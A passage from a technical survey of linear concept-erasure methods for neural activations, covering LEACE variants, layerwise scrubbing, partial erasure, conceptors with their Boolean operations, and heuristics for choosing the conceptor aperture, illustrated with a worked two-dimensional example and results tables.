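He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when a binary concept and a binary task are associated. No edit can then linearly guard the concept both overall and within each task class without also removing the linear task signal. Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the covariance within each task class and leaves whatever the task reveals about the concept. In the table's example, it would preserve profession and remove everything else about gender.

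One study tested LEACE and task-conditional LEACE on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to remove was the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the edited activations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so a test on the whole population would have suggested that the removal worked. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Task-conditional LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and its leakage of tube information within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

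LEACE's guarantee applies only at the edited layer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent from a model's activations. The covariance on the training data fell to zero, apart from rounding error. One attention step later, a linear probe could read the extent nearly as well as without the edit. The model had evidently rebuilt it from information the eraser left behind.

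### Erasing at every layer

Belrose and colleagues address this problem with concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser at every layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model would not work reliably, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer. The algorithm therefore fits them in sequence:

1. Compute the first layer's activations for all the fitting examples.
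2. Fit LEACE to these activations and the concept labels, and store the resulting P and b.
3. Apply the eraser to the activations immediately.
4. Run the next part of the model on the edited activations, and return to step 2 with the output. Stop after the last layer.

When the model is in use, it applies the stored erasers to each activation as it passes through. Each eraser has been fitted to activations that the earlier erasers already changed. In the part-of-speech experiments, Belrose and colleagues placed an eraser at the input of each transformer block, just after the normalisation step, and fitted it on about 4.2 million tokens. Storing the intermediate activations took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them for each layer avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

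LEACE's small edits make it feasible to erase a concept at several layers. According to *LEACE*, using INLP at several layers does so much collateral damage that the model outputs gibberish.

Scrubbing did sometimes fail numerically. At certain layers of some models, the activations grew without limit until the output was no longer a number. An orthogonal projection can never lengthen a vector measured from its reference point, but an oblique one can: in the running example, LEACE moves (0, 2) to (1, 2). The remedy is to mix the LEACE matrix P with the orthogonal projection Q that deletes the same directions:

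P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q.

Belrose and colleagues use this mixture only if P would increase the total variance of the activations, choosing α to keep that variance unchanged. The mixture still guards the concept because PΣ_xz and QΣ_xz are both zero, and its edit is never larger than Q's.

In exact arithmetic, LEACE cannot increase the total variance of the fitting data, because it replaces each coordinate with a regression estimate whose variance is never larger than the original's. The increase probably comes from numerical error, for example from inverting a covariance matrix with some eigenvalues close to zero.

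### Removal along a steering direction

People who work on steering often remove a behaviour by what amounts to mean projection, with zero as the reference point. If s is the difference between the class means, scaled to length one, the edit is

f(x) = x − (sᵀx)s.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is exactly LEACE if the activations are standardised to have mean zero and identity covariance. Whitening then changes nothing (W = I), so the LEACE matrix reduces to the orthogonal projection that deletes Σ_xz, which is parallel to s for a concept with two values.

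Real activations are seldom standardised. When they aren't, the steering recipe still guards the concept, but it usually makes a larger edit than necessary. The result doesn't cover additive steering, which leaves the covariance between the activations and the concept unchanged.

Gaintseva and colleagues also give LEACE a strength β:

P = I − βW⁻¹ΠW.

Setting β = 1 erases the concept, and β = 2 reverses the sign of its covariance with the activations, which is meant to swap the concept for its opposite. The swap works in both directions. In an image generator, β = 2 turned horses into motorcycles, but it also changed the images produced by requests for motorcycles, lowering their score for matching "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 53.3. MidSteer, a more general method, left that score at 70.7. It requires the edited activations to covary with the first concept as the original activations did with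 the second. If the second concept never occurs in the data, its covariance is zero and MidSteer reduces to LEACE.

All of these maps are affine, so a developer can multiply them into the weights of a preceding linear layer, and the edited model then takes no extra compute to run.

### Applying part of the edit

A strength between 0 and 1 turns LEACE into a graded method. Let s now be the fraction of the edit that is applied:

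rₛ(x) = x + s(r(x) − x).

Since r(x) has no covariance with the concept, the covariance between rₛ(x) and the concept is (1 − s)Σ_xz. The distance between the class means shrinks by the same factor, and the edit size is s² times that of the full edit.

Partial erasure with strength s < 1 does not reduce the amount of information in the activations. If LEACE deletes k dimensions, the determinant of the partial map is (1 − s)ᵏ, which is zero only at s = 1. For any smaller s, the map is invertible, so a new linear probe can undo it.

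In the running example, s = 0.8 gives (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, x₂). Applying the old probe weights (2, −1) yields 0.4x₁ − 0.2x₂, which is one fifth of the original score. Every activation's score keeps its sign, so the old probe is as accurate as before, even without retraining.

| Fraction applied, s | Covariance of x₁ with z | Edit size | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 92% |
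| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |

The probe's accuracy stays at 92% until the edit is complete and then drops to chance. In practice, rounding or a penalty on large probe weights may make this drop more gradual, but a partial edit doesn't guarantee that a probe can't recover the concept. A partial edit can still affect the model's later layers, which are fixed. Aimoldin and colleagues make the same point about their closed-form method, which has the geometry of LEACE and an adjustable strength. The softened projection that Shao's team tried, λP + (1 − λ)I, has the same form, with an orthogonal P.

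Another variant limits which directions the eraser deletes. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) study what a medical model learns from raw data beyond the features doctors already use. They treat the doctors' features as a multidimensional concept and whiten both these features and the model's activations, adding a small constant to the variances to limit the effect of noisy estimates. They then pair directions in the two sets by how strongly they correlate, and delete a direction from the activations only if its correlation reaches a threshold τ.

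In an artificial example, the model's activations contained four independent factors, whose correlations with the doctors' features were 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact erasure would delete all four, while any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 preserves the two weakly correlated ones. This selective method is still hard removal, because it either deletes a direction completely or leaves it unchanged. Partial LEACE shrinks directions, but it multiplies all of the concept's whitened directions by the same factor, 1 − s, whereas a conceptor gives each direction its own multiplier.

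## Graded removal with conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrinks the rest. To remove a concept, one fits a conceptor C to activations that express it and then applies the complement, I − C, which shrinks the high-variance directions instead. The data and a single parameter, the aperture α, determine how much each direction shrinks. Jaeger (2014) introduced conceptors for a different purpose in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, and other researchers later applied them to word vectors and language models.

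### Deriving the filter

Let x be an activation measured from some reference point, and let R = E[xxᵀ]. If the reference point is the average activation, R is the covariance matrix. The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²,

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C. The first term is zero when C is the identity, which reproduces every activation exactly. The second is zero when C is the zero matrix. A large aperture makes the second term cheap and pushes C toward the identity.

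Expanding the objective gives

tr(R) − 2 tr(CR) + tr(C(R + α⁻²I)Cᵀ),

and its derivative with respect to C is 2C(R + α⁻²I) − 2R. Setting the derivative to zero yields

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

This is the only minimum, because R + α⁻²I is positive definite and the objective is therefore strictly convex.

C has the same eigenvectors as R, so the problem splits into a separate one for each eigenvector. Along an eigenvector with variance λ, the best weight c minimises (1 − c)²λ + α⁻²c², which gives

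c = α²λ/(1 + α²λ).

The complement multiplies the same direction by

1 − c = 1/(1 + α²λ).

The complement halves the component along a direction with variance α⁻². It multiplies the component by 0.09 if the variance is ten times as large, and by 0.91 if it is a tenth as large.

The penalty has a second interpretation. Suppose we add independent noise of variance α⁻² to every coordinate of x and look for the matrix that best recovers x from the noisy copy. The expected squared error equals the objective above, so the conceptor is also the best linear filter for that noise level. It preserves more of a direction when the signal there is stronger relative to the noise.

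Applying the complement changes a direction's variance from λ to λ/(1 + α²λ)². This is largest at λ = α⁻² and falls on either side. The directions that varied most therefore end up varying less than those with λ near α⁻², which partly reverses the original ranking by variance.

As α goes to 0, C tends to the zero matrix and the complement tends to the identity, which leaves the activations unchanged. As α grows without limit, the multiplier for every direction with any variance tends to 0, so the complement tends to the orthogonal projection onto the directions without variance. If the fitting activations vary in every direction, this limit deletes everything. The number of fitting examples restricts how many directions it can delete. The centred covariance of 100 activations has at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues, so in a space of 2,000 dimensions the limit deletes at most 99 directions.

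### A filter fitted to variance

Fitting a conceptor requires no labels, whereas INLP and LEACE use labels to find the directions they delete. A conceptor depends only on how much the activations used to fit it vary, whatever the cause.

In the running example, x₁ = z + a and x₂ = a + b, the variance is 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The class means differ along (1, 0), but at α = 1 the complement multiplies (1, 1) by 0.25 and (1, −1) by 0.5. It suppresses (1, 1) more strongly even though z is harder to read along (1, 1) than along (1, −1).

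| Aperture α | Multiplier along (1, 1) | Multiplier along (1, −1) | Edit size | Best linear accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 92% |
| Limit as α grows | 0 | 0 | 4 | 50% |

At α = 1, the distance between the class means falls from 2 to 0.79, but the noise shrinks too. A new probe with weights (5, −1) recovers the original score 2x₁ − x₂ exactly, because the complement is invertible at any finite aperture. The original probe still gets 90% right without retraining. LEACE reduces every linear probe to chance with an edit of size 1.5, whereas the graded filter makes a larger edit here and removes no information about the class.

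The same mismatch can arise in a real model. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted a conceptor to positive and negative sentences at the middle layer of OLMo-3-7B and kept only its ten leading directions. On topics left out of the fit, this filter captured 3.7% of the difference between the class means, while the single line through the class means of the fitting data captured 19.0%. Shrinkage doesn't explain the filter's low figure, because it kept its ten directions almost at full strength. The directions with the most variance missed most of the difference between the classes. This was an exception among the 45 combinations of model, concept and comparison that they tested, and when they used the last token instead of the average over tokens, the filter captured more than the line.

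A conceptor can be made more specific to a concept only through the choice of fitting activations. In the extreme case, one fits it to nothing but the two class means, measured from their midpoint. The result is a filter along the difference δ with weight

c = α²‖δ‖²/(4 + α²‖δ‖²),

and its complement is a softened version of mean projection. In the example, at α = 1, it halves x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. As α grows, it becomes mean projection itself.

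### One pole or both

A pole is one side of a concept, such as positive or negative sentiment. Users have to decide whether to fit the conceptor to one pole or both, and which point to measure the activations from, and the effect of each choice depends on the other.

Razdan and Balamurugan fit their complement only to activations that express the target trait, after subtracting the average of those activations. For sycophancy, this subtraction also discards the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses, leaving the variation among sycophantic responses.

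In the example, a conceptor fitted only to the class z = +1, centered on that class's own mean, uses the matrix [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. This matrix is the same for both classes, so it contains no information about z. At α = 1, the conceptor's complement shrinks the class difference to 63% of its length, compared with 40% when the conceptor is fitted to both classes.

The reference point also affects where the activations end up. A complement centred on the mean of the target class pulls activations toward that mean. In the example, it leaves the average positive activation at (1, 0) but moves the average negative one from (−1, 0) to (−0.2, 0.4), closer to the positive class. This is undesirable when the goal is to suppress the positive class. Razdan and Balamurugan's edit also includes a gain, which changes the overall direction of movement.

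Measuring from the midpoint between the classes mostly solves the problem, even with one pole. In the example, the midpoint is the origin, and the second-moment matrix of the positive class about the origin is [[1, 1], [1, 2]] + [[1, 0], [0, 0]] = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. This equals the covariance of the two classes together, so both fits give the same conceptor.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found nearly the same thing in five language models. They fitted conceptors to sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression, each time leaving out one group of texts, such as film reviews or tweets about abortion. They then computed how much of the squared length of the left-out group's mean difference lay within the conceptor's 20 leading directions. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

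| Reference point | Both poles | Positive pole only | Negative pole only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fit's own mean | 75.5% | 52.3% | 48.4% |
| A centre shared by all fits | 75.4% | 78.1% | 80.2% |

Fitting both poles beat fitting only the positive pole in all 15 combinations of model and concept when the poles had separate centres, but in only four when they shared a centre. The benefit of pooling therefore comes largely from preserving the offset between the poles.

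The same group had reported a larger gap in an earlier paper, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026). For sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten leading directions of a pooled fit captured at least 95% of the mean difference, while either pole alone captured about 10%. But they measured this on the sentences used for fitting. They also infer that a conceptor can achieve any effect that additive steering can. This doesn't follow, because a conceptor can't move an activation that is at its reference point, and adding a vector can.

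If the activations are not centred, their average also contributes to R. If x₂ had an average of 10 in the example, the bottom-right entry of R would rise from 2 to 102. At α = 1, the complement would then multiply x₂ by about 0.01. This would almost delete x₂ just because its average is large, even though x₂ carries no information about z on its own.

The advantage of a conceptor also depends on which opposite is chosen. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared sentences describing a symptom, such as "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal", with sentences about flourishing and with explicit denials of the symptom. In Llama-3.1-8B, a ten-direction conceptor captured 44 percentage points more of the contrast with flourishing than the mean-difference line did. For the contrast with denials, the difference was under 4 points, because the single line already captured 80%. Presumably a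 denial differs from the symptom in much the same way for every topic, while flourishing looks different for sleep than for hobbies.

Another option is to fit the conceptor to the differences between matched activations, such as those from responses to the same question under opposite instructions. Taking differences cancels some of the variation that the pair shares. Razdan and Balamurugan found that these conceptors spread their weight over more directions than one-pole fits in all 21 combinations of model and trait, but they did not test them as interventions. Centring is a problem here too, because if every pair differed by the same vector, the covariance of the differences would be zero and the conceptor would miss the concept completely.

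### What pooling adds

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' November 2026 paper splits a pooled conceptor into three parts. Let the poles have shares p and q, covariances R₊ and R₋ about their own means, and a mean difference δ. As before, the pooled covariance is R_w + pqδδᵀ, with R_w = pR₊ + qR₋. At a fixed aperture, the pooled conceptor is

C_pool = C̄ + D + J.

C̄ is the average pole filter, pC(R₊) + qC(R₋). It describes variation within the poles and would stay the same if their means coincided.

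D is the mean-separation term. The conceptor formula can be rewritten as C = I − α⁻²(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, and adding pqδδᵀ to R changes that inverse by a matrix of rank one. With A = R_w + α⁻²I, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

D = [α⁻²pq/(1 + pq δᵀA⁻¹δ)] (A⁻¹δ)(A⁻¹δ)ᵀ.

This term acts along the direction A⁻¹δ, which is close to the mean difference when α is small and approaches the best linear probe, R_w⁻¹δ, as α grows.

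J, the covariance-shape term, is C(R_w) − C̄. It arises because the filter computed from the average covariance differs from the average of the two poles' filters. If one pole has variance 1 along a direction and the other has variance 9, their weights at α = 1 are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. The average variance, 5, gives a weight of 0.83, so J adds 0.13 along that direction. J is zero only if both poles have the same covariance, and it never reduces the weight of any direction.

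In the example, the poles do have the same covariance, so J = 0. At α = 1, the other terms are

C̄ = [[0.4, 0.2], [0.2, 0.6]] and D = [[0.225, −0.075], [−0.075, 0.025]].

They add up to the pooled conceptor, [[0.625, 0.125], [0.125, 0.625]]. D acts along (3, −1), which lies between the mean difference (1, 0) and the best probe (2, −1). D supplies only a fifth of the conceptor's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues), and the other four fifths describe the noise.

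To test the terms, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues applied each partial filter M to the mean difference of a left-out group and computed the reconstruction error ‖Mδ − δ‖²/‖δ‖². They wanted filters that preserve a concept, but the same number is useful for removal. Because δ − Mδ = (I − M)δ, the error is also the share of the difference's squared length that the complement lets through. These are some of the results at the middle layer, with α⁻² set to the average variance per dimension:

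| Model and concept | C̄ | C̄ + D | C̄ + J | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 0.249 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, political stance | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.179 | 0.177 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, sentiment | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| OLMo-3-7B, sentiment | 0.335 | 0.271 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
| OLMo-3-7B, depression | 0.671 | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.480 |

The full conceptor had the lowest error in all 270 comparisons, which covered five models, three concepts, two layers and three apertures. The mean-separation term usually helped more than the covariance-shape term for sentiment, but the covariance-shape term helped more for political stance in all five models. The complement of the full conceptor would shrink the sentiment difference in Gemma-2-2B to 31% of its length (the square root of 0.098) and the depression difference in OLMo to 69%.

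This clean sweep is weak evidence for pooling because D and J only add weight, which brings the filter closer to the identity, and the identity has no reconstruction error. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues rescaled the filters to have equal traces, the full conceptor won 137 comparisons and lost 133. They also replaced each filter with a hard projection onto its 20 leading directions, so that only the choice of directions differed. The pooled version then won 251 of 270 comparisons, with an average margin of 10.6 percentage points across all 270. Pooling therefore seems to find better directions, but the advantage of the full soft filter depends on its greater overall strength.

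Reconstructing a contrast is also a different task from telling its poles apart. In 25 of 30 settings, classifiers that used only D predicted a sentence's pole better than classifiers that used the pooled conceptor's 20 leading directions, and two settings were tied. The complement of a pooled conceptor suppresses all those directions, including many that contribute little to identifying the pole, which may cause collateral damage.

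### NOT, AND and OR

Jaeger defined logical operations that combine conceptors without using the original activations. Suppose A and B are conceptors with the same aperture, fitted to data with second-moment matrices R and Q.

- **NOT A** is the complement, I − A.
- **A OR B** is the conceptor of the summed matrix R + Q. It keeps a direction if either dataset varies along it.
- **A AND B** is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹ if both inverses exist. It keeps a direction to the extent that both datasets vary along it.

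If conceptors A and B share an eigenvector, with weights a and b, AND gives it the weight ab/(a + b − ab) and OR gives it (a + b − 2ab)/(1 − ab). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.10 under AND and 0.90 under OR. For hard projections, NOT gives the perpendicular subspace, AND gives the intersection, and OR gives the combined span.

NOT (A OR B) removes two concepts at once and, by De Morgan's law, equals (NOT A) AND (NOT B). Along a shared eigenvector with variances λ and κ, it multiplies the activation by 1/(1 + α²λ + α²κ). Applying the two complements one after the other multiplies it by 1/((1 + α²λ)(1 + α²κ)), which is smaller. If each complement alone would halve the component along that eigenvector, the logical combination leaves a third of it and the sequence leaves a quarter. If the eigenvectors of A and B differ, the result of the sequence can also depend on the order, while AND and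 OR do not depend on order.

A AND (NOT B) keeps the directions of A except those that are also in B. It could protect a neighbouring concept by fitting A to the concept to be removed and B to the one to be kept, then applying the complement of A AND (NOT B).

Some ordinary rules of logic fail for conceptors. A OR A gives A with its aperture multiplied by √2, rather than A itself, because OR counts the data twice. For the same reason, if one conceptor is fitted to each pole about a common reference point, joining the two with OR gives the conceptor for the pooled, equally weighted data with its aperture multiplied by √2. Jaeger also notes that the distributive law does not hold.

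AND has a problem with small datasets. A conceptor fitted to fewer activations than there are dimensions has no inverse, and Jaeger's general definition of AND then keeps only directions that lie exactly in the spans of both datasets. The spans of two sets of 200 activations in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically intersect only at zero, so the exact result is the zero matrix, even if the sets have similar leading directions. Numerical tolerances may hide this in computed results. NOT A avoids the problem because it is invertible at any finite aperture.

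How much removing one concept affects another depends on their overlap, the average squared cosine between their leading directions. If concepts A and B have the same number of directions and B's directions count equally, hard removal of A deletes a share of B's squared length equal to the overlap. In the steering paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression. Removing sentiment would therefore leave most of the political directions intact, but combining the two concepts with AND would keep little, because they share little. They suggest using AND for related concepts, such as attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights, whose overlap was about 0.50.

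### From recurrent networks to word vectors

Jaeger developed conceptors to make a recurrent network, whose state at each time step feeds into the next, store several patterns and replay any one of them. In one demonstration, he drove a network of 100 randomly connected neurons with two sine waves and two patterns that repeated every five steps, and trained its connections to reproduce all four. Left to itself, such a network mixes the patterns unpredictably. He computed a conceptor for each pattern from the states that it had produced, and inserted it into the update rule:

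x(n + 1) = C tanh(Wx(n) + b).

This kept the network in the region of the chosen pattern, and the network then replayed that pattern accurately. A hard projection onto the span of the states would not have worked for the sine waves. Their states spanned all 100 dimensions, though with very little variance in most of them, so the projection would have been the identity.

Jaeger used the complement to add new patterns without damaging old ones. He combined the conceptors of all stored patterns with OR and treated the complement of the result as free memory, where the next pattern could be stored.

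Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018), in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, used the complement to clean up word vectors. Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath had noticed that the directions in which these vectors vary most largely encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning. Their method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the average vector and deletes the top two or three principal components, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. It multiplies those components by 0 and the rest by 1, whereas conceptor negation multiplies each component by 1/(1 + α²λ).

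Liu and colleagues set α = 2 and compared the methods on seven lists of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, for two collections of vectors.

| Vectors | Original | Top components deleted | Conceptor negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 60.7 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| GloVe | 59.4 | 61.9 | 65.1 |

Conceptor negation beat deletion on all seven lists with GloVe and on five with Word2Vec. On one of the other two, it did worse than the original vectors. It also beat deletion in eight of ten sentence-similarity comparisons. But on one set of machine-translated European Parliament sentences, it lowered the correlation for Word2Vec from 53.2 to 35.1, while deletion raised it to 54.3.

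These results don't isolate the effect of grading, because deletion included subtracting the average vector and conceptor negation did not. Liu and colleagues also took the scores for deletion from Mu and Viswanath's paper. They found no difference between the methods on text classification, where a neural network learns from the edited vectors, and suggest that a network with enough training data can adapt to such a small change. Neither method visibly helped with fastText vectors, which are built partly from the letters within words.

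Removing word frequency is a favourable case for conceptors, because the unwanted feature dominates the variance and no labels are needed to find it. Liu, Sedoc and Ungar (2018), in *Correcting the Common Discourse Bias in Linear Representation of Sentences using Conceptors*, applied the idea to sentence vectors built by averaging word vectors. Averaging strengthens the directions that most words have in common, and the standard remedy was to delete the first principal component. They wanted to suppress the whole region occupied by function words such as *the* and *of*, but found that the vectors of these words span the entire space. A hard projection would therefore delete everything, making it as useless here as it was for Jaeger's sine waves. They instead fitted a conceptor to function words together with the words of the dataset and applied its complement. On pairs of sentences from clinical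 records, this matched human similarity ratings better than deleting the first component, although they reported results only for the training set.

Ungar and Sedoc then worked with other colleagues to use the complement to reduce social bias, in word vectors in 2019 and in the language models BERT and GPT in 2023. The fitting set again served in place of labels, since lists of words associated with a social group determined what the method suppressed.

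### Conceptors in language-model steering

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) applied the method to steering by replacing the usual steering vector with a conceptor, which describes a set of activations as an ellipsoid instead of a single point. Working with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they fitted a separate conceptor to examples of each task, such as giving antonyms or translating. They combined conceptors with the AND operation to make a model perform two tasks at once. They applied C itself to strengthen a behaviour, and had no opposite behaviour to fit.

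In their 2026 steering paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pooled opposite poles and moved to newer models, including Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. They also revived the quota, Jaeger's term for the average eigenvalue of a conceptor, which is 0.625 in the two-dimensional example at α = 1. Within a model, layers with a higher quota usually had better probe accuracy, so they propose the quota as a low-compute guide to which layers a concept can be read from. But on one depression dataset where probes barely beat chance, the correlation nearly vanished in two of the three models.

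Most of this steering work amplifies a concept. Razdan and Balamurugan's October 2026 study is one of the few that use a conceptor's complement to suppress traits in generated text. Their method combines the complement with a centre and a gain, so its effect on a direction depends on more than the conceptor's multiplier.

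## Choosing the aperture

The aperture α determines how strongly a conceptor's complement suppresses each direction, because the complement multiplies a direction with variance λ by 1/(1 + α²λ). The best values researchers have found range from 0.0125 in a language model to about 1,000 in a small recurrent network. These values aren't comparable, since an aperture's effect depends on the scale of the activations.

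### Why α has no absolute meaning

The aperture enters the filter only through the product α²λ. Jaeger writes this as

C(R, α) = C(α²R, 1),

so changing the aperture is the same as rescaling the data. If every activation becomes ten times as large, every variance becomes 100 times as large, and the filter changes exactly as if α had grown tenfold. In the two-dimensional example, where the variances are 3 and 1, α = 10 leaves 0.3% and 1% of the two components. With activations ten times as large, α = 1 would do the same. Jaeger took the name from photography, where the light that reaches the film is proportional to the square of the lens aperture.

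The reciprocal of the aperture, 1/α, is often easier to think about. It has the same units as the activations and is the standard deviation at which the complement halves an activation's component along a direction. An aperture of 0.05 therefore halves the components along directions with a standard deviation of 20. Whether any such directions exist depends on the model, the layer and the reference point, so an aperture that works in one setting may do almost nothing in another.

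### Changing the aperture of a fitted conceptor

Changing the aperture doesn't require the original activations. If C is a fitted conceptor and γ is the factor by which the aperture should grow, Jaeger's formula for the new conceptor is

φ(C, γ) = C(C + γ⁻²(I − C))⁻¹.

Multiplying the aperture α by a factor γ leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and turns each eigenvalue c into c/(c + γ⁻²(1 − c)). This is equivalent to multiplying the odds c/(1 − c), which equal α²λ, by γ². For example, a direction with c = 0.17 at α = 0.05 has odds of 0.205. Raising α to 0.2 multiplies the odds by 16, to 3.28, which gives c = 0.77. The complement then leaves 23% of that direction instead of 83%.

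Widening a conceptor's aperture by a factor γ narrows its complement's aperture by the same factor: I − φ(C, γ) = φ(I − C, 1/γ). Eigenvalues of exactly 0 or 1 never change. So if the activations used to fit the conceptor did not vary along a direction, the complement leaves that direction unchanged at every finite aperture. Rounding can break this rule, as Jaeger found when numerical errors at very large apertures inflated eigenvalues that should have been zero.

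### Jaeger's two criteria

In his hardest test of pattern replay, Jaeger loaded a network of 500 neurons with four chaotic patterns, fitted a conceptor to each at an aperture of α = 1, and then increased the aperture. Judging by eye, he found the best reproductions at apertures between 630 and 1,000. He proposed two ways to find such values automatically.

One is to minimise the attenuation, which is the share of the network's signal that the conceptor filters out while the network runs:

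a = E‖z − Cz‖² / E‖z‖²,

where z is the network's state just before filtering. As α grows, the attenuation first falls and then reaches a trough, and the replayed pattern is most accurate near the bottom. The trough presumably exists because a narrow conceptor cuts into the pattern itself, while a wide one lets the network drift into states that don't belong to the pattern. It need not be the lowest point overall. For sine waves, whose states vary in every direction, the attenuation eventually falls again as C approaches the identity, which filters out nothing.

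This criterion depends on the feedback loop between the conceptor and the network. On a fixed set of activations, the attenuation of C only falls as α grows, so minimising it would select an infinite aperture. The attenuation of the complement only rises with α, so minimising it would select α = 0, which removes nothing.

Jaeger's other criterion needs no trial runs. It selects the aperture at which the squared norm of the conceptor, ‖C‖², changes fastest as log α increases. Differentiating the eigenvalues shows that this rate is

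4 Σ c²(1 − c).

A single direction contributes most when c = 2/3, or α²λ = 2, where the complement leaves a third of it. The rule therefore tends to give an aperture at which the complement partly suppresses many directions. In Jaeger's tests it mostly agreed with the attenuation criterion, but the aperture it gave was slightly too small for two patterns that repeated every five steps.

The norm criterion can be computed for a language model, and it adapts to the scale of the activations. But it counts every direction equally, so many low-variance directions that reflect wording could outweigh the few that represent the concept.

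Jaeger calls both criteria "purely heuristic". He tried dozens of others, some of which worked as well, and points out that a theory would first have to define a good aperture for each task. A good aperture for replaying a pattern preserves that pattern, while one for removing a concept has to suppress the concept and spare everything else. Neither criterion uses information about which directions belong to the concept and which don't.

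### A target quota

The quota tr(C)/d is the average eigenvalue over all d dimensions. It always increases with the aperture α, so each achievable quota corresponds to exactly one aperture, which a simple search can find. Fixing the quota makes filters comparable across models of the same size in that they cover the same share of dimensions.

The number of fitting examples limits how high the quota can go. For example, 100 centred activations vary in at most 99 directions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions the quota stays below 2.5% at any aperture. A target of 10% is therefore impossible, and a target of 2.4% deletes almost everything in the span of the fitting data.

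Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues came close to this limit in their steering paper when they computed quotas at α = 10. They fitted each conceptor to 200 sentences, so its trace could not exceed 200. In Gemma-2-2B, the trace averaged 196.4 for sentiment, 197.3 for political leaning and 197.8 for depression. They interpret this order as a sign of increasing complexity, but for removal it matters more that all three conceptors were nearly saturated. The complement of the sentiment conceptor would leave an average of 2% of the component along each of the 200 directions, so in practice it would be a hard projection.

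At apertures from 2 to 50, the quota was informative about which layers make a concept easiest to read. In their November 2026 paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the quota at α = 10 had an average correlation of 0.789 with probe performance across layers. The correlation fell to 0.216 after they adjusted for depth and the total variance of the activations. Most of the association therefore reflects how both quantities change with depth. Choosing the layer with the highest quota gave slightly worse probes, on average, than always choosing the middle layer.

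None of this identifies a good quota for removal. Two filters can have the same quota even if one suppresses the concept and the other suppresses topic and sentence length.

### Scaling by the average variance

A simpler rule sets

α⁻² = tr(R)/d,

the average variance per dimension. The complement then halves a direction of average variance. The rule takes one line of code and cancels out the scale of the activations, which makes it a reasonable way to compare models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used it for most of the geometric tests in the November paper.

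With few fitting examples, the rule removes much more than it appears to. If 99 of 4,096 dimensions contain all the variance, the average variance among those 99 is 41 times the average over all dimensions. The complement would leave only about 2% of a direction with that variance. Dividing the trace by the number of directions that vary, instead of by d, would avoid this problem.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tested α⁻² at ten times and one tenth of the average variance. The table shows their reconstruction errors converted into the share of the class difference's length that the complement would leave on texts not used in the fit.

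| Model and concept | α⁻² ten times the average variance | α⁻² equal to the average variance | α⁻² a tenth of the average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, sentiment | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B, political stance | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| OLMo-3-7B, depression | 71% | 69% | 69% |

The aperture grows tenfold from left to right. This cuts the remaining sentiment difference in the Qwen and Gemma models by more than half but has almost no effect on the remaining depression difference in OLMo. The fitting set for OLMo had fewer than 200 sentences, which covered only a small part of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and much of the difference between new texts lay outside that part. A wider aperture cannot help in such a case, but better or more varied fitting examples might.

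The two-dimensional example shows how much the rules can differ. The table also includes the simplest rule, α = 1/√λ, where λ is the largest variance. This rule halves the component along the strongest direction.

| Rule | α | Multiplier along (1, 1) | Multiplier along (1, −1) | Class difference left | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the strongest direction | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 64% | 0.81 |
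| Average variance | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 55% | 1.19 |
| Quota of 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 52% | 1.34 |
| Steepest change in norm | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 35% | 2.16 |

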